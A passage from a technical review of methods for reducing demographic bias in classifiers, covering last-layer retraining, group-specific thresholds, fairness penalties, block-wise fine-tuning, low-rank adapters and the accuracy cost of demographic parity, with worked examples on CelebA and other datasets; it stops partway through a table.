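In the invented network with a hair feature h and a sex feature s, the original head is z = 4.08h + 1.37s − 2.51, and the best head for balanced data is z = 4.08h. One stitch that makes this change replaces h with h + 0.615 and s with 0. Another leaves s unchanged and replaces h with h − 0.336s + 0.615. Sulaiman and Roy describe their layer as turning a biased representation into an unbiased one, but the second stitch gives the same fair predictions as the first while its output still reveals everyone's sex.

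The two methods therefore choose from the same set of classifiers, and can differ only in how training selects one. Let w be the "blond" row of W minus the other row, and let v = Sᵀw be the corresponding difference for the stitched network. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v, the gradient with respect to S is wgᵀ. Training with learning rate η and weight decay λ, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, changes v as follows:

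v ← (1 − ηλ)v − η‖w‖²g.

Training the head directly moves its two rows by equal and opposite amounts, which gives

v ← (1 − ηλ)v − 2ηg.

Training the stitch is thus the same as training the head with the learning rate multiplied by ‖w‖²/2 and the weight decay divided by it. If ‖w‖² were 0.5, the stitch would behave like a head with a quarter of the learning rate and four times the weight decay. Momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, does not change this. The stitch still differs in two minor ways. It has its own random starting point, and weight decay on its biases pulls the constant towards that of the original head instead of towards zero.

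Sulaiman and Roy used the same momentum and weight decay for both methods. In effect, they compared two training settings for one kind of classifier.

These settings may also explain a result that Sulaiman cites as evidence for the stitch. FDR reached a lower loss than the stitch on the balanced data but a higher loss on the validation set. Sulaiman attributes this to overfitting by FDR, and argues that the stitch acts earlier in the network, where information about bias is still present. But the stitch and the FDR head receive the same features. Slower training or stronger weight decay could produce the same pattern, so an engineer should tune both for the head before adding a layer.

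The equivalence holds only if the added layer is linear. Sulaiman and Roy describe it as linear in the journal version and leave nonlinear layers to future work, and the thesis also restricts it to linear layers. An activation function after the layer would break the equivalence, so anyone who reuses the released code should check that there isn't one. If FDR is post-processing, the Fairness Stitch as described cannot be in-processing.

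### Thresholds for each demographic group

By Savani and colleagues' definition, last-layer training is intra-processing, because it returns new weights instead of a rule that turns predicted probabilities into labels. The distinction affects what a repair can achieve. In the invented network, a woman with a hair feature of 0.28 and a man with one of 0.95 both get an original score of zero, so no rule that uses only the score can treat them differently. The balanced head gives them scores of 1.14 and 3.88.

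The post-processing rule of Hardt and colleagues avoids this problem by using the person's sex as well as the score. If it labels as blond the women who score above −1.14 and the men who score above −3.88, it makes the same decisions as the balanced head.

A new head reweights hundreds of features, so it can change how people are ranked within a demographic group, which separate thresholds for each group cannot do. For example, if the original score ranks many blond men below non-blond men, a new head may be able to correct those rankings.

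Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, explain how to choose the thresholds. Each threshold gives a demographic group a false positive rate and a true positive rate. A rule can also choose between two thresholds at random, which produces any pair of rates on the straight line between theirs. Exact equalized odds requires a pair of rates that is attainable for every demographic group. Among those pairs, the algorithm picks the one with the lowest expected cost:

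C_FP × P(y = 0) × FPR + C_FN × P(y = 1) × (1 − TPR),

where C_FP and C_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative.

Exact equality can require deliberate mistakes. Suppose that at a false positive rate of 0.10, the best attainable true positive rate is 0.90 for women and 0.80 for men. One way to equalise them is to ignore the photographs of one woman in eight, chosen at random, and label each of these women blond with a probability of 0.10. The true positive rate for women is then

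7/8 × 0.90 + 1/8 × 0.10 = 0.80,

and their false positive rate is still 0.10. This is levelling down, since no man benefits. Cruz and Hardt reduce the need for it by allowing the rates to differ by up to a chosen tolerance r and finding the cheapest solution with linear programming. In their illustration, a tolerance of 0.05 was enough to make random decisions unnecessary.

### Heads that imitate group thresholds

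A head can apply different thresholds to women and men without receiving anyone's sex, if the features reveal it. Lohaus and colleagues build such a head on purpose. They train a network with two linear heads on the same features. One head, f, produces the score for the task. The other, g, predicts sex, for example as a number close to 0 for women and 1 for men. They then combine the two:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂.

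If g is exactly 0 or 1, F is positive when f exceeds −a₂ for a woman or −(a₁ + a₂) for a man. Since both heads are linear, they merge into one head with weights w_f + a₁w_g and constant b_f + a₁b_g + a₂. The finished network has the standard architecture and takes only the photograph as input. Lohaus and colleagues search for the a₁ and a₂ that maximize validation accuracy within a chosen demographic-parity limit.

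In tests on eight CelebA tasks, the merged head reduced the demographic-parity gap by 50% or 80%. Its accuracy was always within one percentage point of the accuracy of thresholds that used the recorded sensitive attribute. Training the whole network with a penalty achieved the 80% reduction on only one of the tasks.

Networks trained with a penalty can end up making much the same decisions as a combination of f and g. For attractiveness, such a combination matched a penalised network's decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random seed did. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's g with the median value for the other sex. In the fairest networks, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% when they retrained a network with a new seed.

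This raises a legal question in the United States about disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, prohibits "different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests for different races or sexes, even as affirmative action. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network that systematically behaves like a set of group thresholds has the same legal problem as explicit thresholds, even if it infers a person's sex. This is their interpretation, not a court ruling, and they limit it to areas such as employment, education and housing. They also note that EU law allows more latitude.

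Their test can also indicate different treatment after a repair has removed it. In the invented network, a₁ = 2.74 and a₂ = 1.14 turn the original head into z = 4.08h, which does not depend on sex. Yet replacing a man's g with a woman's would lower his score by 2.74, and 24% of blond men would lose the correct label, because the test changes g but not the original score f, which already includes a penalty for men.

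The concern is stronger for demographic parity, the criterion that Lohaus and colleagues studied. To label the same share of each sex blond, the invented network would need a lower hair threshold for men, because fewer men are blond. Equalized odds does not require a lower threshold for men here, since the hair feature is equally informative for both sexes. If the feature were less informative for men, equalized odds could also require treating the sexes differently.

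### Whether post-processing performs worse

Calling last-layer training post-processing is a criticism only if post-processing is inferior, which in theory it can be. Cruz and Hardt cite Woodworth and colleagues (2017), who constructed predictors and loss functions for which post-processing is not optimal. This could also happen in the earlier example, where the true positive rate was 0.90 for women and 0.80 for men. If the features contain evidence about blond men that the original score does not use, a new head might raise the men's rate, whereas changing the thresholds at the same false positive rate can only lower the women's.

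Cruz and Hardt also cite a theorem by Hardt and colleagues that supports post-processing. If a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions under squared loss, post-processing them produces a predictor that is close to optimal among all those that satisfy equalized odds.

Cruz and Hardt tested which applies in practice by training 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks from a US census survey, including income and health insurance coverage. They used 20 methods, some with fairness constraints, and treated race as the sensitive attribute. On each task, they took the model with the most accurate underlying scores and set a separate threshold for each race. At every level of unfairness, the adjusted model matched or beat all 1,000 models, within 95% confidence intervals. Further tests, including one on medical survey data, brought the total to 11,000 models and led to the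 same conclusion.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons put post-processing at a disadvantage in two ways. Researchers often required exact equality from post-processing but only approximate equality from competing methods. They also compared methods built on different original models, so a method could look better because it started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt correct for the second problem with "unprocessing", which sets a fair model's group thresholds to maximize accuracy without a fairness constraint. This shows how accurate the model's underlying scores are. On three of the five tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, so such training can be useful even when group thresholds are later adjusted for fairness.

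An engineer can use the same procedure to check whether FDR does more than set thresholds. The engineer first chooses the most accurate group thresholds for both the original score and the FDR score. If the FDR score is no more accurate, the new head has probably not found better evidence in the features. The engineer then adjusts the original score's thresholds to match FDR's equalized-odds gap and compares the two methods' accuracy on new photographs. Group thresholds require the sensitive attribute at prediction time, so FDR may still be preferable when that attribute is unavailable.

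Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. They suggest that thresholds did so well because methods such as gradient-boosted trees probably produce nearly optimal scores on tabular data. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) also uses tabular data, the Adult income dataset. It tried 10,000 combinations of thresholds on the scores of a logistic regression. The best combinations gave a better trade-off between accuracy and disparate impact (a difference in how often groups receive the favourable label) than an in-processing algorithm by Liu and Vicente. The study attributes this to limitations of that algorithm, not to the thresholds' use of the sensitive attribute. Choosing the best combinations on the test data favours the thresholds, but probably only slightly with 40,222 people.

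Savani and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they compared post-processing with several intra-processing methods on three tabular datasets and on CelebA, where the task was to detect smiling. The simplest method multiplies every weight in the network by a random number close to 1, repeats this many times and keeps the best version. Another optimises one layer at a time. A third trains another network to estimate the bias in each batch of data, then uses those estimates to fine-tune the original. The intra-processing methods did significantly better than post-processing overall, and the third method worked best on CelebA.

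This comparison has the first problem that Cruz and Hardt describe. Savani and colleagues scored each method by its balanced accuracy if its bias was below 0.05, and gave it zero otherwise. The intra-processing methods optimised this score directly, while the post-processing methods minimised only their own fairness measures. Savani and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, but point out that intra-processing sometimes achieved both a higher score and a lower bias.

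A fairness layer combines training with a correction of the outputs. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, the layer comes after the head and replaces each batch of scores z with the closest scores p that satisfy a fairness constraint. For the CelebA smiling task, it minimises

‖p − z‖²

while keeping the difference in average score between demographic groups within a small tolerance.

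With a single binary attribute, the solution adds one constant to every woman's score and another to every man's, which is the same as giving each sex its own threshold. Suppose a batch contains 60 women with an average score of 1 and 40 men with an average of 0, and the tolerance is zero. The layer subtracts 0.4 from each woman's score and adds 0.6 to each man's, so both averages become 0.6.

Unlike ordinary post-processing, the layer is active during training, so the rest of the network can adapt to it. This improved accuracy on the smiling task. A ResNet-18 trained with the layer had an accuracy of 0.904, compared with 0.885 for one corrected the same way only after training. Across five networks, the advantage ranged from 0.5 to 3 percentage points. These results are some evidence against correcting only the outputs of image classifiers. However, equal average scores do not guarantee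 equal error rates, and the study did not compare the layer with thresholds chosen for maximum accuracy.

The layer also needs each person's demographic group at prediction time. Because it adjusts a whole batch at once, the label for a photograph can depend on which other photographs are in the batch. A different algorithm handles small batches. It allows individual batches to break the constraint but keeps the average violation within the limit over time.

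## When to train earlier layers instead

A new head can only reweight the features it receives. In the invented network with the single feature u = h + s, blond men and non-blond women have the same value of u, so no head can separate them unless an earlier layer changes. But training earlier layers means fitting many more weights, and a network with enough trainable weights can satisfy a fairness penalty on its training data without becoming fairer to new people.

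### How a penalty vanishes during training

In the equalized-odds penalty, a blond man whose predicted probability of being blond is p adds 1 − p to the measured misses. Raising his score z changes this amount at the rate

d(1 − p)/dz = −p(1 − p).

The size of the rate falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A large network can reach such probabilities for every training photograph, even if it has to memorise the blond men one by one. Each group's error rates are then close to zero, and so are the differences between groups and the penalty's effect on the weights. Raising α hardly helps, because α multiplies a number that is nearly zero. Penalties on group losses weaken in the same way.

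Cherepanova and colleagues tested this on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They trained all the layers of a DenseNet-121, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, to detect five conditions such as fluid around the lungs. They applied a fairness penalty to the training images in some runs and to a held-out validation set in others. The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

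| Fairness objective | Applied to | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal losses | Training set | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds | Training set | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity, as a ratio | Training set | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Max-min | Training set | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| Equal losses | Validation set | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
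| Equalized odds | Validation set | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Demographic parity, as a ratio | Validation set | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

The training gap was already 0.002 without a penalty, which left almost nothing to correct. On the test set, the equalized-odds penalty nearly doubled the gap, from 0.047 to 0.087. All three runs that applied the penalties to held-out images also had a larger test gap than the network without a penalty. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted the penalty on those images too.

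The test gaps are imprecise because the test set has only 234 images, including about 105 of women. If 30 of those women had a given condition, an AUC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.05. Averaging over five conditions reduces the noise, but an increase of 0.04 could still be chance. On the validation set, which has about 44,700 images, applying the equalized-odds penalty on the training set left the gap at 0.007 and lowered the average AUC from 0.753 to about 0.74. So the experiment is good evidence that the penalty did not help, and weaker evidence that it made the network less fair. The one apparent success, the equal-loss penalty, could also be chance, and it widened differences between age groups.

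These penalties also do not measure AUC. Two groups can have equal error rates at one threshold but different AUCs, which may be why the penalties did not narrow the AUC gap even on the validation images they applied to.

Cherepanova and colleagues used a larger test set in their face-recognition experiments, with 9,177 photographs of 1,000 people who did not appear in training. They trained networks to identify people in CelebA and penalised the difference in loss between men and women. The penalty narrowed the accuracy gap on the training photographs but barely changed it on new ones. Face-recognition systems discard the head after training and match people by the network's features, so the penalty might have made only the head fairer. To check, the researchers kept the head and tested it on new photographs of the training people, and again found no improvement.

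In another experiment, a 152-layer network was trained to separate women's faces from one another more strongly. On new photographs of people in the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On photographs of unfamiliar people, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points because accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. An engineer who trains earlier layers should therefore test the repair on people absent from the training data as well as on new photographs of people in it.

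Training the whole network sometimes works. Group DRO, which trains every layer, greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Du and colleagues had some success with an equalized-odds penalty on three-layer networks for tabular data. Those networks had only 50 units in each hidden layer, and the researchers stopped training early based on validation performance. Both choices make it harder for a network to memorise the data.

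### Training one block at a time

Surgical fine-tuning, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2022, updates one part of a network and freezes the rest. The best part to update depends on how the new data differ from the old. For corrupted images, such as blurred ones, Lee and colleagues found that training the first few layers worked best. They also proposed an automatic rule, Auto-RGN, based on the relative gradient norm. For a layer with weights θ and loss gradient g, this is

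‖g‖ / ‖θ‖.

A high ratio means that fitting the new data would take a large change relative to the size of the layer's weights, so Auto-RGN gives that layer a higher learning rate.

Mao and colleagues applied surgical fine-tuning to hair-colour prediction in CelebA. They divided their ResNet-18 into an input layer, four blocks of convolutional layers and the last layer, and trained each part separately on the group-balanced sample with each of their fairness objectives. In the table, the accuracy and the gap come from training with the equalized-odds penalty, and the worst-group accuracy from training with the max-min objective. The parameter counts follow from the standard ResNet-18 design.

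| Part trained | Parameters | Weighted accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Input layer | 9,500 | 0.916 | 0.182 | 0.423 |
| Block 1 | 148,000 | 0.903 | 0.071 | 0.860 |
| Block 2 | 526,000 | 0.896 | 0.081 | 0.833 |
| Block 3 | 2.1 million | 0.883 | 0.084 | 0.812 |
| Block 4 | 8.4 million | 0.883 | 0.135 | 0.770 |
| Last layer | 1,026 | 0.863 | 0.109 | 0.781 |
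| Layers chosen by Auto-RGN | – | 0.888 | 0.096 | 0.778 |

Training Block 1, 2 or 3 beat training the last layer on all three measures. Auto-RGN produced a smaller gap than the last layer but did not match Block 1, and its worst-group accuracy was no better than the last layer's. Training the input layer kept the highest overall accuracy but did little to improve accuracy for blond men.

From Block 1 to Block 4, the gap widens and worst-group accuracy falls as the number of parameters grows. Overfitting could explain this, since the balanced sample has only 6,276 photographs, which gives Block 1 about 24 parameters per photograph and Block 4 more than 1,300. Confirming this would require training gaps for the separate blocks, which the published results do not include. Depth could also explain the pattern, since the blocks differ in how much of the network can respond to the change.

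The comparison somewhat understates how well training the last layer works. In the main experiment, the same method on the same task had an accuracy of 0.892 instead of 0.863, with a nearly identical gap of 0.107 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.803. Mao and colleagues do not explain the difference. Against the main experiment's result, Block 1's advantage in accuracy shrinks from 4 points to about 1, but its gap is still 0.036 smaller and its worst-group accuracy 5.7 points higher. For accuracy equality, Block 1 had a gap of 0.010, larger than the last layer's 0.003 in the main experiment.

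These results are promising but come from a single dataset. If the gap is in true positive rates, 0.036 amounts to six or seven of the 180 blond men in the test set. Averaging over twenty random seeds does not remove the uncertainty from such a small sample if every run uses the same 180 men. Picking the best of several blocks by its test result also tends to overstate how well that block would do on new data. Better data might help the last layer just as much, since DFR did well on this task with held-out photographs and no fairness objective.

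Training an earlier block can produce features that are not linear combinations of the old ones, because the block's output passes through further nonlinear layers. A new head cannot do this, and neither can the linear layer in the Fairness Stitch.

Training an early block also takes more computation, because each change to Block 1 makes the stored features out of date and the images must go through the rest of the network again. A thousand steps on all 6,276 photographs require as many image passes as 39 rounds of training on the full CelebA training set.

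### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning every layer also carries a risk that does not depend on any fairness penalty. Kumar and colleagues (2022) used a two-layer linear network to explain why it can do worse than a new head on unfamiliar data. Let B turn an input x into features and let v be the head, so that the prediction is vᵀBx. For a squared-error loss of ½(vᵀBx − y)², one training step with learning rate η changes the features of any other input x′ by

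−η(vᵀBx − y)(xᵀx′)v.

The factor xᵀx′ measures how closely the two inputs align. If x′ is perpendicular to every training input, its features do not change. But the head adapts to the changed features of the training inputs, so it may no longer suit the features of x′.

The other factor, vᵀBx − y, is the prediction error. A randomly initialised head makes large errors, so the first steps of training can change the features a lot before the head is useful. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network. This raised average accuracy by about 1% on familiar data and 10% on unfamiliar data, compared with ordinary full fine-tuning.

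Their experiments concern changes in the type of data, not demographic groups, but the mechanism suggests that an engineer who trains earlier layers for fairness should start with a head already fitted to balanced data. It also suggests a risk for rare groups. If the training set contains few people who resemble a new blond man, fine-tuning may improve the model's features for everyone else but not for him.

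### Evidence that the last layer is enough

Another way to compare depths is to edit individual weights. In *FairFLRep*, Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) look for the weights most responsible for a trained network's bias and replace only those. For each weight in a chosen layer, they measure how strongly it affects the output and how sensitive the loss is to it. They give more importance to weights linked to the worse-treated demographic group, then select those that no other weight beats on both measures. A particle swarm search tries new values for the selected weights, moving each candidate towards the best settings found so far. The search selects candidates by a fairness measure alone, so it doesn't directly protect accuracy.

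Openja and colleagues compared this repair on the last layer with the same repair on a deeper layer. For images, they used two older networks, the small LeNet-5 and the much larger VGG16, to predict a person's sex. The sensitive attribute was also sex in one set of tests, and race or age in the other.

With LeNet-5, repairing the last layer worked about as well as repairing a deeper one, or better. On one face dataset, it was clearly fairer but slightly less accurate. With VGG16, repairing the deeper layer was slightly better on some fairness measures for the face datasets UTKFace and FairFace when sex was both the label and the sensitive attribute. When race or age was the sensitive attribute, repairing the last layer generally worked better, and on CelebA it was both fairer and more accurate.

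The results on tabular data were mixed. The deeper repair was sometimes fairer on MEPS and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and sometimes more accurate on MEPS and on a dataset of student grades. Openja and colleagues suggest that bias spreads through more of the network when a dataset has many input variables. That fits MEPS, which has 40 variables, and the student data, which have 28, but not COMPAS, which has only 6.

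The study tests one search method as much as it tests the layers. A deeper layer usually has many more weights, and a swarm search may not find good values for them even when gradient descent would. The study therefore does not contradict the block-by-block results of Mao and colleagues, who trained every weight in a block. It does show that changing part of the original last layer can often improve fairness as much as changing part of a deeper one.

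Du and colleagues also got better results with the last layer when they tested representation neutralization. On MEPS, retraining only that layer instead of the last two brought the equalized-odds figure closer to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. It also raised the ratio of favourable predictions between white and non-white people, ideally 1, from 0.964 to 0.971. On CelebA, the ratio between the sexes rose from 0.836 to 0.966, but accuracy there was too low for this to be strong evidence.

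They also tried debiasing the encoder by training the earlier layers for fairness before neutralizing the head. The results on MEPS were as follows.

| Training of the earlier layers | Layers retrained afterwards | Accuracy | Equalized-odds figure | Ratio of favourable predictions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | Last two | 0.839 | −0.099 | 0.964 |
| Standard | Last one | 0.837 | −0.076 | 0.971 |
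| Equalized-odds penalty | Last two | 0.834 | −0.049 | 0.980 |
| Adversarial | Last two | 0.826 | −0.085 | 0.971 |

In adversarial training, a second classifier is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the features, while the network learns features that make this difficult. This method narrowed the equalized-odds difference only slightly and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Retraining one layer on the ordinary features did better on both measures. The encoder trained with an equalized-odds penalty halved the difference and lowered accuracy by half a point, so training the earlier layers can bring a gain that retraining the head alone did not achieve here. However, that encoder was trained with recorded race, whereas neutralization with ordinary features used guesses of race. Each row also shows only one setting of a method that can trade accuracy for fairness, and Du and colleagues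 did not combine the debiased encoder with a one-layer head.

Adversarial training did even worse in face-recognition tests by Cherepanova and colleagues. When they altered men's features to resemble women's, the gap in accuracy between the sexes fell from 4.6 to 1.8 points, but only because accuracy fell more for men (from 94.1% to 87.7%) than for women (from 89.5% to 85.9%). When they altered women's features instead, the gap grew to 8.4 points.

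Removing all information about sex from the features can make equalized odds unattainable for an informative classifier. Any classifier using those features would predict blond hair at the same rate for both sexes, which satisfies demographic parity. But if blond hair is more common in one sex, an informative classifier can't satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

### Low-rank adapters

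Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes a network throughout its depth but restricts the size of the change. It keeps a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. Because the rank r is small, the adapter has fewer parameters than W₀, r(d + k) instead of dk. B starts at zero, so the network initially behaves as it did before the adapter was added.

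ViT-Base, a vision transformer of a common size, has 768 × 768 matrices. Each holds 589,824 weights, and a rank-4 adapter for one has 6,144. Adapting two matrices in each of the 12 layers takes about 147,000 parameters, or 0.17% of the network, which is almost as many as Block 1 of a ResNet-18 has. Each adapter can shift its matrix's output in only four directions, which limits how freely the network can memorise rare cases.

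Such a small change might also leave the pretrained network's bias in place. Ding and colleagues (2024) compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on image and language models and found no consistent pattern. In some experiments the adapters made differences between groups worse, but in many they were as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer. A low rank therefore does not ensure fairness by itself, and the adapter's training objective matters more.

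*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* tests three such objectives for organisations that cannot share sensitive data. A developer has photographs with task labels, and an auditor has other photographs labelled by sex. Both start from the same frozen ViT-Base and exchange only adapters, so the developer never sees the sex labels or a classifier that predicts sex.

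The auditor first trains an adapter to recognise sex. In "unlearning", the developer subtracts this adapter from the network before training another for the task. Adversarial training alternates between the two adapters. The third method adds a penalty intended to keep the task adapter orthogonal to the auditor's, so that the task relies on different directions in the features.

Unlearning brought no clear benefit. Adversarial training narrowed some gaps but lowered accuracy. For age in UTKFace, for example, it cut the difference in false positive rates from 0.087 to 0.064 and lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 87.2%. The orthogonality penalty slightly raised accuracy on all four tasks, but changed the difference in true positive rates very little on three of them. On the fourth, recognising baldness in CelebA, it cut that difference from 0.433 to 0.017.

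That improvement probably involves very few people. The published rates imply that only three or four women in the test set were bald, and that the ordinary adapter labelled about six women as bald. The fall from 0.433 to 0.017 would then mean that about two more women were labelled correctly. The 0.433 figure also had a standard deviation of 0.181 across three random seeds.

The printed formula raises a further doubt. For one of the adapter's two matrices, the penalty is

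‖A_taskᵀ A_sex − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. Orthogonal adapters would make A_taskᵀ A_sex zero, but this expression is smallest when the product equals I. Another term in the loss pushes each matrix's columns to be perpendicular and of length one, and under that condition the product equals I only if the two matrices are identical. As printed, the penalty would therefore pull the task adapter towards the one that recognises sex. Removing I corrects it, and anyone who reuses the method should check which version the code contains.

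### Adapters that switch on for some people

An adapter can also be active for only some inputs. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) adds a small detector that estimates from a network's intermediate features whether an input belongs to a minority group. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the network switches on a low-rank adapter. Otherwise it runs unchanged.

The adapter learns from sets of three examples. The first, a, comes from the minority group. The second, b, has the same label but comes from the majority, and the third, c, is a contrasting example. If D is the distance between two examples' features, training minimises

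max(0, D(a, b) − D(a, c) + m),

where m is a chosen margin. This draws the minority example towards the majority example with the same label and away from the contrasting one.

The detector protects overall accuracy because the adapter may harm people who do not need it. Let q be the minority's share of the population, t the share of the minority that the detector flags, and f the share of the majority that it flags by mistake. If the adapter changes accuracy by Δ_min for the minority and Δ_maj for the majority, overall accuracy changes by

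q t Δ_min + (1 − q) f Δ_maj.

Suppose the minority is 10% of the population, and the adapter raises its accuracy by 10 points but lowers the majority's by 2. Without a detector, overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points. With a detector that flags 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority, it rises by 0.72 points. This calculation assumes that the adapter affects flagged people the same way as the rest of their group, which may not hold if the detector misses the most unusual cases.

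Zhou and colleagues tested FairNet on CelebA, but they predicted sex and treated blond hair as the sensitive attribute, which reverses the usual task. Their results are therefore not comparable with results for predicting hair colour. In the table, all methods except standard training and group DRO had sensitive labels for only part of the data.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Equalized-odds figure (points) |
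|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 95.8 | 77.9 | 10.6 |
| DFR | 94.3 | 86.0 | 7.7 |
| Group DRO | 94.0 | 87.4 | 4.7 |
| FairNet | 95.9 | 86.5 | 5.6 |
| FairNet, adapter always on | 94.1 | 86.7 | 5.3 |
| FairNet, ordinary classification loss | 95.8 | 81.2 | 8.5 |

FairNet's worst-group accuracy was only half a point higher than that of DFR, which retrains just the last layer, but its overall accuracy was 1.6 points higher. The detector accounts for the higher overall accuracy, which fell to 94.1% when the adapter was always on. On MultiNLI, FairNet beat DFR by 2.4 points in worst-group accuracy and 1.4 points in overall accuracy.

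FairNet's gains depended on training the adapters to bring the groups' features together, not just on access to earlier layers. In the last row, the adapters were trained with an ordinary classification loss instead and reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.2%, almost five points below DFR.

Separate adapters can reduce bias on separate attributes. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, Zhou and colleagues first added an adapter for posts about African Americans and then one for posts about women. With BERT, the equalized-odds figure fell from 20.1 to 9.8 points for race and from 12.9 to 8.2 for gender, and accuracy stayed close to 79.8%. With DistilBERT, a smaller model, both equalized-odds figures also fell, but the demographic-parity gap for gender grew from 7.4 to 12.9 points.

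When the adapter corrects for a protected attribute such as race or sex, FairNet estimates each person's demographic group and then applies different weights. This raises the legal question of disparate treatment more directly than a single new head does. The developer also has to monitor the detector, because if it becomes less accurate, some people who need the correction will not get it.

### Conditions for training earlier layers

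An engineer should first fit a balanced head on held-out data. If its accuracy is too low in one group, the engineer can train a small nonlinear head on the same features to test whether they contain the needed information. If the nonlinear head succeeds, the engineer can keep it and leave the earlier layers frozen. If it also fails, the features may mix the core and spurious signals too thoroughly to separate, as u = h + s does, and an earlier layer has to change. Mixed neurons like those Le and colleagues found are not enough to show that the signals can't be separated.

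Training more layers is also worthwhile when the pretraining did not suit the task. Training the features on the task made FDR about ten points more accurate on UTKFace, but it hardly helped balanced heads on Waterbirds, where the pretraining already suited the task.

The rarest group must have enough examples for the number of weights being trained. With 1,569 photographs per group, Mao and colleagues got good results from training Block 1, but training Block 4 did no better than training the last layer. No study here establishes a minimum number of examples per weight. An engineer with a few dozen minority examples has little reason to expect success with a block of 148,000 parameters, and should start with the smallest block or a low-rank adapter. Some of the rarest group must also be kept out of training, so that the engineer can compare blocks on people the network has not memorised.

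Finally, training earlier layers requires access to the model's weights. If a provider returns only features, the engineer can train a new head but can't change earlier layers. The privacy arrangement with separate developers and auditors works only if both have the same frozen model and can insert adapters into it. FairNet also requires control over the model at inference, because it switches adapters on and off for each input.

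## When fairer predictions cost accuracy

A repair can lower accuracy for several reasons. Mao and colleagues' fairness penalty lowered it by between 1.5 and 2 points, and features unsuited to the task lowered it by about ten points on UTKFace. Better data or features might have reduced these losses. But when the label is more common in one demographic group than in the other, no method can achieve demographic parity without losing accuracy.

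### The minimum cost of demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how large this cost must be. Let r_a be the base rate of demographic group a, which here is the share of its members who are blond, and let q_a be the share whom the network labels blond. With no errors, q_a would equal r_a. Each error changes the number of "blond" labels by one, so the error rate is at least the distance between the two shares:

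Err_a ≥ |q_a − r_a|.

Demographic parity requires the same labelling rate q for both demographic groups. Adding the two inequalities gives

Err_0 + Err_1 ≥ |q − r_0| + |q − r_1| ≥ |r_0 − r_1|.

The last step holds because the distance from r_0 to r_1 through q can't be shorter than the direct distance. The two error rates therefore sum to at least the difference in base rates, so at least one demographic group has an error rate of half that difference or more.

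In the CelebA training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. Under exact parity, the error rates for women and men must add up to at least 22.2 percentage points, so at least one of them must be 11.1% or higher. This minimum holds for any features and any classifier, so training more layers cannot lower it.

The effect on overall accuracy depends on the size of each demographic group, which the bound does not include. Suppose a network classified everyone's hair colour correctly. It could reach parity by labelling 15,138 non-blond men as blond, which would lower its overall accuracy to 90.7%, or by labelling 20,959 blond women as not blond, which would lower it to 87.1%. The first option causes fewer errors only because CelebA contains fewer men than women. If men were 1% of the photographs, mislabelling the same share of them would lower overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Zhao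 and Gordon warn that overall error can be small even when the error for a minority is large.

Allowing some difference between the labelling rates lowers the minimum. If the rates may differ by g, the same argument gives

Err_0 + Err_1 ≥ |r_0 − r_1| − g.

On CelebA, a tolerance of 0.10 reduces the minimum sum from 0.222 to 0.122.

The bound sets a minimum for total error, not for the error that a repair adds. Suppose a model has an error rate of 20% in each of two demographic groups, and the groups' base rates differ by 10 points. Its error rates already sum to 40 points, which is above the 10-point minimum, so the bound doesn't imply that parity would reduce accuracy.

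*Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan, 2026) reports a minimal drop in performance when a model is trained to hide sensitive attributes, with a demographic-parity penalty added to its loss. This is compatible with the bound if the groups' base rates are similar, if some parity gap remains, or if the original model made many errors. The penalty also compares average predicted probabilities, which can match even when the model gives the groups positive labels at different rates. If everyone in one group has a probability of 0.4, while half of the other group has 0 and half has 0.8, both averages are 0.4, but a threshold of 0.5 would select nobody from the first group and half of the second.

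### Why equalized odds can cost accuracy

A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates, so enforcing this criterion reduces accuracy only when prediction is imperfect. When hair colour is unclear in a photograph, a network trained for average accuracy uses the person's sex to help predict it.

In the invented network with a hair feature h and a sex feature s, retraining the head on group-balanced data lowered average accuracy from 95.9% to 92.3%. Most of that loss did not come from treating the sexes alike. Balanced data also make blond and non-blond people equally common, which equalized odds does not require. A head can instead use a single threshold for both sexes and keep the true share of blond people, 14.9%:

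z = 4.08h − 1.74.

| Group or measure | Standard training | Single threshold | Balanced data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
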